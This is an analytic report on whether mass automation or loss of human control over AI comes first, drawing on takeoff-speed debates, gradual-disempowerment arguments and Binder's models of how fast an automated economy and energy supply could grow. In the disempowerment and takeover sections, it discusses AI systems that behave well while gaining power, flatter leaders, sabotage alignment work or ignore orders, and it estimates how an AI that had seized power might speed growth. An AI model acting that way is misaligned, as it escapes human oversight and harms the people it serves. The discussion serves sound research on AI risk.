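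## Why automation could come before loss of control

AI might also do much of the world's work for years before it could overpower anyone. The arguments for this order are about work that AI actually does, and most of them require automation on a very large scale, but not of 99% of paid tasks.

### Weaker AI and earlier growth

Christiano argued in 2018 that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of extremely powerful AI would have almost as much impact. Somebody should therefore build AI that could raise growth to, say, 50% a year before anyone builds AI that could double world output in a year. He thought the gap would probably be years, rather than months or decades. AI able to overpower people would then arrive after weaker AI had transformed the world and many people had become alarmed.

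How much warning people get from the economy depends on how abruptly growth accelerates. Here are two hypothetical paths that start from ordinary growth of 3% a year.

| Year | Growth if the rate doubles each year | Growth if the rate quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 48% |
| 4 | 24% | 192% |
| 5 | 48% | |
| 6 | 96% | |
| 7 | 192% | |

On the slower path, output more than doubles over years 2 to 5, before growth comes close to 100% a year, which makes this a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. On the faster path, output nearly triples in year 4 without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. Christiano has put the chance of such a jump at about 30%.

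He considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a jump, since a fairly small change in brains gave humans an enormous advantage. But evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can. He also accepts that nuclear weapons are a big exception to the usual pattern of gradual improvement. He expects weaker AI to improve itself too, only more slowly.

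Kokotajlo's main reply is that growth may lag behind what AI can already do. Suppose AI that could raise growth to 50% a year exists in 2030, and AI that could overpower people exists in 2033. If companies need one year to put the weaker AI to use, growth takes off in 2031 and people get two years of warning. If they need five, growth takes off in 2035, two years after the stronger AI exists, which is too late for a warning. The weaker AI comes first in both cases, as Christiano predicts. They therefore disagree about whether deployment takes longer than the next big advance in capability, which Christiano doubts.

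Kokotajlo also describes a future where takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition and people still pass the point of no return first. A government takes over the country's main computing centers and uses them to build a human-level AI that can neutralize its opponents but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. A shortage of chips, the AI's price and the remaining restrictions on it then hold back growth, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Evidence that the economy will accelerate gradually therefore doesn't quite show that people will keep control as it does.

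### Why research might have to wait for the economy

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett give a different reason to expect automation first. They think AI will change the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs, and that AI research can't get far ahead of the rest of the economy. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* contrasts this view with the more common story of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion, in which physical production accelerates as machines build machines.

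US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and Erdil and Barnett attribute only 0.4 percentage points of this to public and private research and development (R&D). About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on R&D labor, so AI companies have far more to gain by automating ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that these figures might understate the value of research. But they calculate that even if research drove all growth in efficiency, 1% more R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labor.

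This is a good argument about where AI companies will earn their money, but a weaker one about the order of events, because a company could earn nearly all its revenue from ordinary work and still use enough chips for research to build AI that could overpower people. The order depends more on whether research can go fast without a much larger economy to support it.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI could set off a runaway acceleration by improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. They think the odds would be about even if only researchers' effort mattered, but research also needs experiments. They point out that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing 3- to 4-fold a year, which suggests that experiments contribute a lot.

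For comparison, Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. At that elasticity, a company where labor and computing power start out equally important could never raise its research effort more than about fivefold without more chips, however many AI researchers it added. They say the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. To go further, AI would have to help make more chips, which means spreading through chip factories, their suppliers and probably much of the rest of the economy. People would keep control for longer because further AI progress would depend on this automation.

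A tenfold improvement is only 3.3 doublings, while Greenblatt thinks it would take about 12 to make five years of progress in one year. A tenfold improvement could still be enough if AI were already close to an overpowering capability when the improvement began. Erdil and Barnett also admit that the elasticity for AI research could be high enough for a runaway acceleration. They consider this unlikely mainly because other industries don't work that way.

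They also doubt that AI could do research before it could do most other jobs. They judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 listed tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve physical work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. This is convincing for medicine, but AI researchers don't do this kind of lab work. Robots still struggle to use a dustpan, while AI already leads about a quarter of the research work at Anthropic, by the company's own measure.

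Some of Erdil and Barnett's evidence has also become weaker. They wrote that people had already automated significant parts of research without any dramatic acceleration. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is far from an explosion but suggests that automating part of the work can have a noticeable effect.

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had also worked at Epoch, later founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. According to the description of their podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two. Besiroglu told Patel that he was slightly more optimistic than Erdil about how soon AI could do literally all remote work. Both have a commercial interest in broad automation, though that doesn't make their calculations wrong.

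Erdil and Barnett expect AI to displace workers in several highly disruptive waves before it greatly accelerates growth or science, and expect these waves to shift public opinion profoundly. If they are right, people would see the change coming, and governments would have the motive and the time to prepare.

### Losing control by no longer being needed

Automation could also be how people lose control, in which case it has to come first. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that companies, governments and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to function. AI could end that need without any AI system seeking power.

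The process begins when AI can do a worker's job better or for less money. Companies that keep employing people lose business to those that use AI, so even reluctant companies switch. Managers then let AI make decisions too, because waiting for a person to approve each one slows the company down. As wages shrink, people lose influence over what the economy produces. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to please them. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, including material about AI itself.

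Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages have less money to campaign with, and a government that relies on AI to draft and enforce its laws may struggle to write one that restricts AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that people could lose control in this way even if every AI did exactly what its operator told it to.

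Automation would have to go very far before people lost the bargaining power that comes from their work. If people did only 5% of the work in an economy, but that 5% included repairing the power grid, a strike could still stop nearly everything. Workers in an essential industry would start to lose this power only when machines could just about run the industry alone, including its physical work, which is Cotra's stage of adequacy. Even then, a strike would be very expensive until machines became much better at running the industry.

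In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano worries that goals that are easy to measure will gradually replace the goals people really have, because AI is good at pursuing measurable goals. For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might end up suppressing complaints. At first people notice such problems and fix the measurements. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand, so they need AI to fix it, and that AI also pursues measurable goals. He thinks there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Some countries might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

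Christiano then adds AI systems that seek influence and, as in Greenblatt's story, behave well while people give them more power. At some point society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. He expects such a failure to come during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when a few failures could set off others. It might also happen quietly, as when a general gives an order and finds that the army's automated systems ignore it.

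Both parts of Christiano's story require fairly broad use of AI. He writes that broad use becomes less likely the faster takeoff is, and that in a fast enough takeoff the same problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory. These routes to loss of control are therefore a reason to expect automation to come first mainly if takeoff is slow, and they don't show that it will be.

Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment might take just a few years, and is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover.

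### Whether people would let it happen

People who lose their wages may still have other income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans would still own the machines and could tax anything AI systems earned themselves. An imaginary country of 100 people shows what this might look like.

| | Before automation | After automation |
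|---|---|---|
| Wages of the 90 people who own no capital | 60 | 0 |
| Profits of the 10 people who own it all | 40 | 300 |
| Total income | 100 | 300 |

The country is three times as rich, and a 20% tax on profits would replace all the lost wages. But the 90 people would have to get the tax passed after losing the power to strike. If they failed, only a few people would still control AI.

According to the notes, scenarios where every human loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either this extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If AI were well aligned, the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would have truthful and extremely capable advisers, who could warn them that they were about to lose power. These leaders are few enough that they could probably agree to prevent it.

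This is a strong objection to the claim that well-aligned AI would disempower everyone. It is weaker if AI is slightly misaligned, because the leaders' advisers might then tell them what they want to hear. The notes describe such a case, in which about 20 AI developers and hundreds of companies that adapt their models compete for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, so companies supply it, and people who insist on the truth gradually lose influence. This might not last, because millions of superhuman AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime. They would either succeed or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and sabotage would bring back the risk of a deliberate takeover.

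A slow process also gives people time to respond. People could study gradual disempowerment as it happened and use AI to help them, whereas it could be too late to start preparing once an AI was openly trying to seize power. How much this helps depends on whether the problem becomes obvious before people lose the means to fix it. For example, voters whose government has stopped responding to them would be in a much better position if they noticed in the second year of mass unemployment rather than the tenth.

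In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes these scenarios for leaving out resistance. In the version by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people would organize, fight over AI and change how it spreads. They might do so early, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money, and workers could similarly strike before AI replaces them.

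He argues that such reactions could redirect or reverse the spread of AI, or cause a sudden crisis before the technology does. This makes a long, quiet decline less likely, but it doesn't clearly favor either order. Resistance might keep AI under control while automation continues. Or it might block automation in ordinary jobs while companies and armies keep developing AI in private, in which case loss of control could come first.

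### What the economic data show

The share of American companies telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take another 13 years to reach 100%. Even 100% would be far from near-full automation, because a company can use AI without handing over any whole job to it.

AI has had no clear effect on world output so far. Even Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year, while Kokotajlo counts growth as accelerated once it passes about 9%. US labor productivity has historically grown by about 2% a year, and even twice that rate would be well below both figures.

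AI does more in software than in most other industries, but its effects shrink as the work gets closer to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Weak links, the steps that AI doesn't speed up, could explain much of this. If coding took 36% of the time needed to release a program, and AI made coding 2.8 times as fast but left the other steps unchanged, releases would rise by 30%. The real explanation is probably more complicated, since coding activity is not the same as coding speed, and some of the extra code may not be worth releasing.

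Output statistics might also fail to show a large change in what AI can do. Suppose AI makes half of the things people buy 10 times cheaper and the rest stay the same price. The same shopping would then cost 45% less. If that half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, the shopping would cost almost 50% less. AI's abilities could be vastly greater in the second case, but the statistics would differ little.

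### What each order predicts

The two orders make quite different predictions about the last few years before people lose control.

| | Loss of control first | Mass automation first |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Speeds up far more than the rest of the economy | Speeds up mainly as AI helps supply more chips |
| Use of AI by companies | Could still be limited | Widespread, with AI doing much of the work |
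| Productivity growth | Could still be about 2% a year | Far above 2%, probably for several years |
| Jobs | Could be mostly unchanged | People have lost jobs in many industries |

But the figures for 2026 are compatible with both orders. Suppose AI currently adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and that this doubles every year. After three years it adds 0.8 points, which an ordinary recession could hide. After seven years it adds 12.8 points. An economy heading for mass automation could therefore look as unremarkable for years as one where people were about to lose control of AI that few companies had adopted.

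The gap between AI companies and everyone else is slightly more informative. Anthropic's research has doubled its pace while only 22% of American companies use AI, which is roughly what we would expect if AI research were speeding up before the rest of the economy automates. But AI companies would be the first to use their own products whichever came first, and Anthropic's research may slow down again if the company runs short of chips.

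Forecasters have also disagreed about what AI revenue implies about takeoff speed. In a 2023 debate, one supporter of slow takeoff expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. He took the fast-takeoff view to mean that AI would earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year by then, with each tenfold step equally likely. AI revenue of about $1 billion a year had already ruled out two of the six steps, which made slow takeoff 1.5 times as likely relative to fast takeoff as before. Revenue of $100 billion a year would rule out four steps and raise that factor to three.

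His opponent replied that the theory of fast takeoff can't be used to predict how much money earlier AI will earn, just as the law of conservation of energy can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays. He could believe that today's kind of AI would become as important as the internet and that a different kind would later take off suddenly. This position is reasonable, but it becomes harder to hold as the existing kind of AI takes over more of the economy.

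Weak growth is also poor evidence for a sudden takeoff. In a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, one commenter argued that if AI has little economic effect, people should expect a slow takeoff without economic consequences rather than a fast one. AI could improve steadily for a decade while regulation or bottlenecks held back output.

Measuring how long each new capability takes to spread would be more useful. If companies needed five years to adopt what AI could do in 2023 but only one year to adopt what it can do in 2026, Christiano's order would become much more plausible. If the delay stayed at five years while AI companies made several years' worth of progress each year, output figures would reflect less and less of what existing AI could do.

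## Why energy use would rise late: the first doubling

AI is even harder to see in energy statistics than in productivity statistics. It has become important to the companies that make turbines and transformers, but it still uses less than 1% of the world's energy. Energy production probably couldn't double until machines could build mines, factories and power stations without human labor, and the doubling would then take several more years.

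### How much energy AI uses now

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) puts the electricity use of data centers at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. Both figures include data centers unrelated to AI.

The IEA estimates that data centers used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and will use about 3% in 2030. Its figures imply that the world uses very roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year. Total energy use is much larger, because most cars, furnaces and boilers burn fuel. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of final energy consumption (the energy that reaches users), so the world total is about 430 exajoules, or 120,000 TWh. Primary energy, which also counts the heat that power stations waste, is larger still.

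| | Electricity use | Share of world electricity | Share of today's final energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers in 2025 | 485 TWh | about 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Data centers in 2030 (projected) | 950 TWh | about 3% | 0.8% |

Data centers' electricity use is growing quickly from this small base. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that it rose by 17% that year, while world electricity demand rose by 3%. Data centers added about 70 TWh, roughly 8% of the world increase of about 900 TWh. That share should stay similar. According to *World Energy Outlook 2025*, the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the IEA's forecasts, world electricity demand will rise by almost 1,000 TWh a year until 2035, with data centers and AI making up less than 10% of the increase.

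The effect is much bigger for some countries and industries. Data centers account for almost half of the expected growth in American electricity demand to 2030, and more than half in Japan. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Yet the agency found no sign in share prices that investors expect AI to lift the energy sector as a whole, which it attributes to AI's demand being too small.

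To double the world's final energy use on their own, data centers would have to use about 250 times as much electricity as they did in 2025. At 17% growth a year, this would take 35 years. If all data centers grew by 50% a year, as those focused on AI did in 2025, it would still take almost 14 years.

AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The agency estimates that this could add 1% to 4% to world energy demand by 2035, and that known uses of AI could save about 3% over the same period, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. But its estimates assume that AI makes people more productive, mainly in office work and other services, and don't cover an economy where robots build more robots.

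### How fast a machine economy could copy itself

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tries to work out how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work that people do now, but that they use today's production methods and invent nothing new.

His main evidence is the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminum smelting, for example, include electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Together they make it possible to trace everything that goes into a factory and into the machines that built it.

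Suppose a group of factories makes $100 of goods a year. It uses up $50 of them as materials and needs another $10 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $40 for expansion. If it takes $70 of buildings and equipment to produce $100 of goods a year, the group can grow by 40 ÷ 70, or about 57% a year. This is its maximum self-reproduction rate, the rate at which it grows if it reinvests all its output.

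The calculation for a whole economy has the same form. Let x be a list of how much each industry produces. The table A gives the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the buildings and equipment needed for each dollar of annual output. If every industry grows at the rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

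Only one mix of industries solves this equation with every industry producing something. That mix grows fastest, and its g is the maximum self-reproduction rate.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this to 398 American industries. He assumes a robot costs $30,000 and can work nearly all the time, and he uses a mid-range estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The answer depends on how many hours a week factories run.

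| Use of equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Day and night, with normal maintenance | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.56 means growth of about 75% over a year.

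Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra machines are of little use without people to operate them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If factories could also produce the workers, it would make sense to reinvest much more.

The result holds up fairly well under other assumptions. In data from 18 rich countries, the average doubling time is 1.3 years once Binder leaves out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable. Germany is the slowest at 1.8 years. More expensive mining and fuel, along with construction delays, lengthen the American doubling time under day-and-night operation from 0.88 to 1.2 years. If people also consume a good part of the output, it rises to about 2.2 years.

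Energy affects the doubling time more than most materials do. With day-and-night operation, but before counting construction delays or consumption, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.4 years. Solar power with four hours of battery storage lengthens it to 1.5 years, though that much storage wouldn't keep a factory running through the night.

All of this describes what an automated economy could do, but people might not allow it. Someone who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder expects that some country would allow it, because any country that did would become vastly richer than the rest. His argument is about politics, so input-output tables can't show whether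 it is right.

### Why today's economy can't start at that pace

An economy that doubles every year has to consist largely of industries that make things for other industries. The American economy does not.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
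| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |

Machinery's share of the economy would have to become about 16 times as large. Until then, investors with unlimited money would mostly bid up the price of the few machines available.

Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model. Investors set up a separate robot economy, which starts with no capital and reinvests everything it produces. Let K be the value of its capital and g its maximum self-reproduction rate. The existing economy produces Y a year, which stays constant, and sends a share s of this to the robot economy. Each year, the robot economy's capital therefore grows by

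gK + sY

Starting from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the robot economy produces as much as the old one. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year, this happens when K = kY. Setting the two expressions for K equal and solving for the time gives

T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ s)

About 13% of American GDP currently goes to physical capital such as buildings and equipment. With g = 0.6 and k = 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if s = 13% and 12.5 years if s = 0.1%. Binder gives rounded figures of five and twelve years. The next table varies s and g, with k still at 3.

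| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

The amount invested has little effect on when the doubling happens. In the middle column, investing 130 times as much brings it forward by only eight years, because the robot economy soon produces far more for itself than investors send it.

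The growth is also easy to miss at first. With 13% invested and g = 0.6, the robot economy produces 6% as much as the old economy after one year, 17% after two and 36% after three. It catches up a year and a half later.

These times are probably a little too long for a model this simple, because k = 3 describes the whole present-day economy, including its houses. A robot economy that grows at a rate of 0.6 by reinvesting its output must produce at least 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital. Its k is therefore at most about 1.7, which shortens the 4.5 years to about 3.6. On the other hand, in the model the robot economy can use whatever investors send it, but much of today's investment goes into things like housing, and homebuilders can't simply switch to making machine tools.

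### The full model and the slow growth of utilities

Binder's full model deals with this by dividing the American economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides which of them to expand, but no industry can produce more than its equipment allows. The planner must also keep supplying people with everything they consume today. Binder tracks energy through utilities, the industry that supplies electricity and piped gas.

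| Output of utilities, compared with the start | Equipment used as now, free labor | Equipment used as now, robots and computing paid for | Day-and-night operation, robots and computing paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In this model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, partly because energy production is already a large part of the economy. The planner can multiply machinery output by diverting a modest amount of resources to it, but cannot do the same for power. Power stations and grids also need a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity sold.

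The planner may also finish the power stations sooner by expanding the machinery industry first. Suppose the industry makes one unit of equipment a year, and doubling the power supply takes 16 units. If all the equipment goes straight into power stations, the job takes 16 years. If the industry instead spends two years doubling its own size every six months, it can then make 16 units a year and finish the power stations in the third year. Economists call a general version of this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip can save time by going out of the way to reach a fast road.

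For the same reason, the second doubling comes much sooner than the first. By then the economy has its machine factories, and most of the adjustment is over.

Utilities are an imperfect stand-in for total energy. Electricity makes up roughly a quarter of the world's final energy use, so doubling it alone would raise the total by only about 25%. In Binder's model, fuel use grows too, because factories keep burning the same kinds of fuel they burn now. If a real robot economy ran mostly on electricity, the electricity supply might double well before total energy production did.

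The model also starts from the United States economy, which imports many of its machines. China makes far more machinery and metal, so it would presumably start closer to the fastest-growing mix. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data. This is a serious gap because the first doubling might well happen in China.

### How the assumptions change the result

The 2.4-year figure assumes that every new factory works as soon as the planner pays for it. Construction delays change the figure more than anything else. In the next table, "saving" means the largest share of output that can go to investment, and every row assumes day-and-night operation.

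| Saving | No construction delay | Average delay of six months | Average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | about 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because materials keep arriving until just before the factory opens. He therefore thinks that robots working day and night could cut the average delay to four to six months.

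That seems reasonable for robots with some experience, but less so for the first ones. If factories also kept today's working hours, the first doubling would take longer than anything in his preferred range. A six-month delay adds 1.7 years to the fastest case. If it added the same to the 4.3 years for present-day use of equipment, the total would be about six years.

The saving rate has a limited effect on how fast utilities double. Raising it above about 70% wouldn't speed up the doubling, because machine factories can expand only so fast, however much money they receive. Even if people consumed 80% of output and saved only 20%, utilities would double in under six years, ignoring construction delays.

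Scrapping old buildings and equipment for parts doesn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people are using most of them, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making steel. Scrapping saves a few months at most, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the materials.

The supply of robots could be more of a problem. In the day-and-night case, the model has about 20 million robots by around year four. If companies now make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, production would have to double roughly every four months to reach that total. Binder cites an Epoch AI study that found production of 5 to 15 million a year plausible by 2030 if demand surged. That supports the size of his estimate, but it doesn't show that the robots would be good enough to replace people.

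Binder is less worried about jobs that robots can't do. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, displaced workers could move into those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Retraining would take time, but far fewer workers would have to switch jobs for the first doubling than for 20-fold growth, so a few tasks that robots can't do would probably not delay it for long.

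Finally, the model starts with today's economy and an AI that can already do everything. In reality, investors might hesitate for a year or two before redirecting their money. But companies would have been building robots and chip factories for years before AI could do everything, so part of the adjustment might already be over. Binder doesn't estimate the net effect.

### Delays in building power supply today

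The power industry is already struggling with far slower growth than this. In 2025, orders for gas turbines rose by 70%, and the IEA warns of a supply crunch. Transformers have become harder to get, and data centers often wait for a grid connection. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, notes that developers often finish a data center in two or three years, while the power sector is long used to flat demand and short of supplies and workers.

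Some developers have responded by planning their own gas-fired power stations. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these American projects have started clearing land or building. The stations also need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center uses, because AI training causes sudden swings in demand. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to supply data centers by 2030. Even 27 gigawatts running constantly would produce only about 240 TWh a year, or 0.2% of the world's final energy use.

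Adding these waiting times to Binder's estimates would be wrong. A customer may wait years for a transformer that takes three months to make, because other orders come first. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore counts only the three months. It also assumes that AI removes all the time spent on permits and other paperwork.

Counting only manufacturing time makes sense for an economy that already has enough transformer factories. It is less convincing for the first doubling, when much of the work is building those factories and buyers have to queue for transformers in the meantime. Binder's model limits how much each industry can produce, but its 71 industries are very broad. Transformers and washing machines belong to the same industry, so in the model a washing machine factory can help make transformers. A shortage of one specialized part could therefore delay real power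 stations without appearing in the model.

Governments can change the rules for permits. A government that was at war or afraid of falling behind a rival might approve a power station in days, while one whose citizens were losing their jobs to robots might refuse to approve any.

### Whether robots have to come first

Energy use could rise earlier if AI made human workers much more productive. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that people following AI's instructions could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots did all the work. Their estimate combines a doubling of worker productivity, a threefold gain from better-run organizations, and a doubling of the number of people doing manual work. If that happened, energy production would very likely double before physical work was fully automated.

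Binder's results suggest that tenfold growth would take longer. Even with free labor, utilities in his model need 4.1 years to double and 7.2 years to grow eightfold if equipment is used as it is now. More or better workers can't remove that limit without more power stations. His model assumes that only longer working hours can get more out of existing equipment, but better management could too, so Davidson and Hadshar may still be right about the direction. Doubling energy production once also requires far less than a tenfold rise in output.

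Whether energy rises "after automation" also depends on which date for automation a forecaster uses. Binder counts from the point when AI and robots could do every task, when hardly any of the robots exist. By his figures, each robot does the work of about four full-time employees, so 20 million robots could replace about 80 million people. In the same version of the model, utilities have already quadrupled by the time there are that many robots. Energy production could therefore double several years after physical work became automatable, but before robots were doing most of it.

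This matters less for office work, which AI could take over without waiting for robots. If near-full automation excludes physical work, it could come well before either date for the energy doubling. Faster-growing energy sources could narrow the gap, particularly advanced solar panels that quickly produce as much energy as it took to make them.

### Whether a takeover would shorten the wait

An AI that had taken power might not care about protecting living standards. Binder's model always includes that protection, so what follows about how much faster such an AI could double energy production is only an inference from his figures.

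If people would otherwise have limited saving to 30%, raising it to the useful maximum would shorten the first doubling from 5.3 years to 4.1, assuming a six-month construction delay. The AI could also cut consumption below today's level, which would free electricity from homes and shops, along with steel and construction equipment. This would help, but much of what people consume is of no use for building power stations, and the shortage of machine factories, the main cause of the delay, would remain.

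Ignoring permits and local opposition might save more time. If this cut the average construction delay from a year to six months, the first doubling would come about a year and a half sooner. A violent takeover could delay the doubling by damaging factories and power lines, or by leading workers to abandon them.

A takeover might bring the first doubling of energy production forward by a year or two if people would otherwise have moved slowly, and by much less if they were already investing as fast as they could. It probably could not make energy production double within months using today's methods. Diverting resources from people would help most at the beginning, because early investment has the longest time to compound. But the AI would also have the fewest robots then, and so the strongest reason to keep human workers fed, housed and willing to work.

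## How fast energy use could grow after the first doubling

Much of the time before the first doubling is spent building machine factories, which an economy only has to do once. In the version of Binder's model where utilities take 4.3 years to double, the second doubling takes another 1.9 years and the third 1.5. After that, the maximum self-reproduction rate limits growth to roughly one doubling a year with today's production methods. Nine more doublings after the first would take a little over ten years and bring energy use to about 1,000 times its starting level, the figure in the *AI Timelines* question. For comparison, world energy use has grown about tenfold in the past century.

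Binder doesn't expect production methods to stay the same for that long. Within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would have invented better methods.

### Production without human needs

Factories and mines make many of their purchases today only because they employ people. Binder estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow if it stopped making these purchases and could also use any past or present production method. The table assumes that factories run day and night, that the economy reinvests everything it produces, and that AI shortens construction delays.

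| Change in production | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Remove whatever exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also improve management, build shorter-lived equipment and use more robot labor | 1.28 to 1.41 | about 6 months |
| Remove human needs, and use older methods for the goods that are easiest to compare | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Use older methods more widely, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

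Binder is most confident about the savings from no longer providing for human workers. The biggest would come from eliminating offices, followed by services such as payroll and personnel management. Excavators could also be built without cabs, and factories without bathrooms or parking.

Shorter-lived equipment helps because durability is worth little when growth is fast. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so it makes sense to build a cheaper machine that wears out sooner. It is very uncertain how much less such machines would cost. Binder used Claude's estimates for each type of equipment, not measurements.

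Older methods help because they needed fewer machines, though more workers. A 1947 steel mill might employ 50 people where a modern one employs five, but it needs less equipment per ton of steel. Binder estimates that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8% of the worker's current wage, which could make the old mill the better choice.

Overall, he thinks the economy could double every four to eight months with existing or historical methods. Construction delays make it hard to go much faster. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate r if every factory opened immediately, but each one takes L years to open. Its actual growth rate, g, is then given by

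g = r × e^(−gL)

With a delay of half a year, raising r from 1 to 10 raises g only from 0.70 to 2.65. Making the factories ten times as productive therefore makes the economy grow less than four times as fast.

### Energy payback time as a ceiling on growth

These growth rates mostly assume that factories keep burning fossil fuels. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and climate effects to limit the use of coal and gas. If the economy switched to solar and nuclear power at today's production costs, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

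Solar power slows growth because today's panels take a long time to produce as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. Even if all the energy went into making more panels and nothing else limited growth, the energy supply could grow by at most a tenth of its current size per day, compounded continuously. It would take at least 6.9 days to double (10 × ln 2).

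Binder calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for an all-electric economy running on today's solar panels. At that payback time, doubling takes at least about 1.1 years, and shortages of other things raise the minimum to 1.4 years.

Today's solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive decades outdoors. Binder designed a system that only has to last a year. The panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheets farmers lay over soil, and weighs about 100 grams per square meter. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Robots unroll the film and staple it to the ground. Iron-air batteries supply power at night, and aluminum lines carry power up to 1,000 km.

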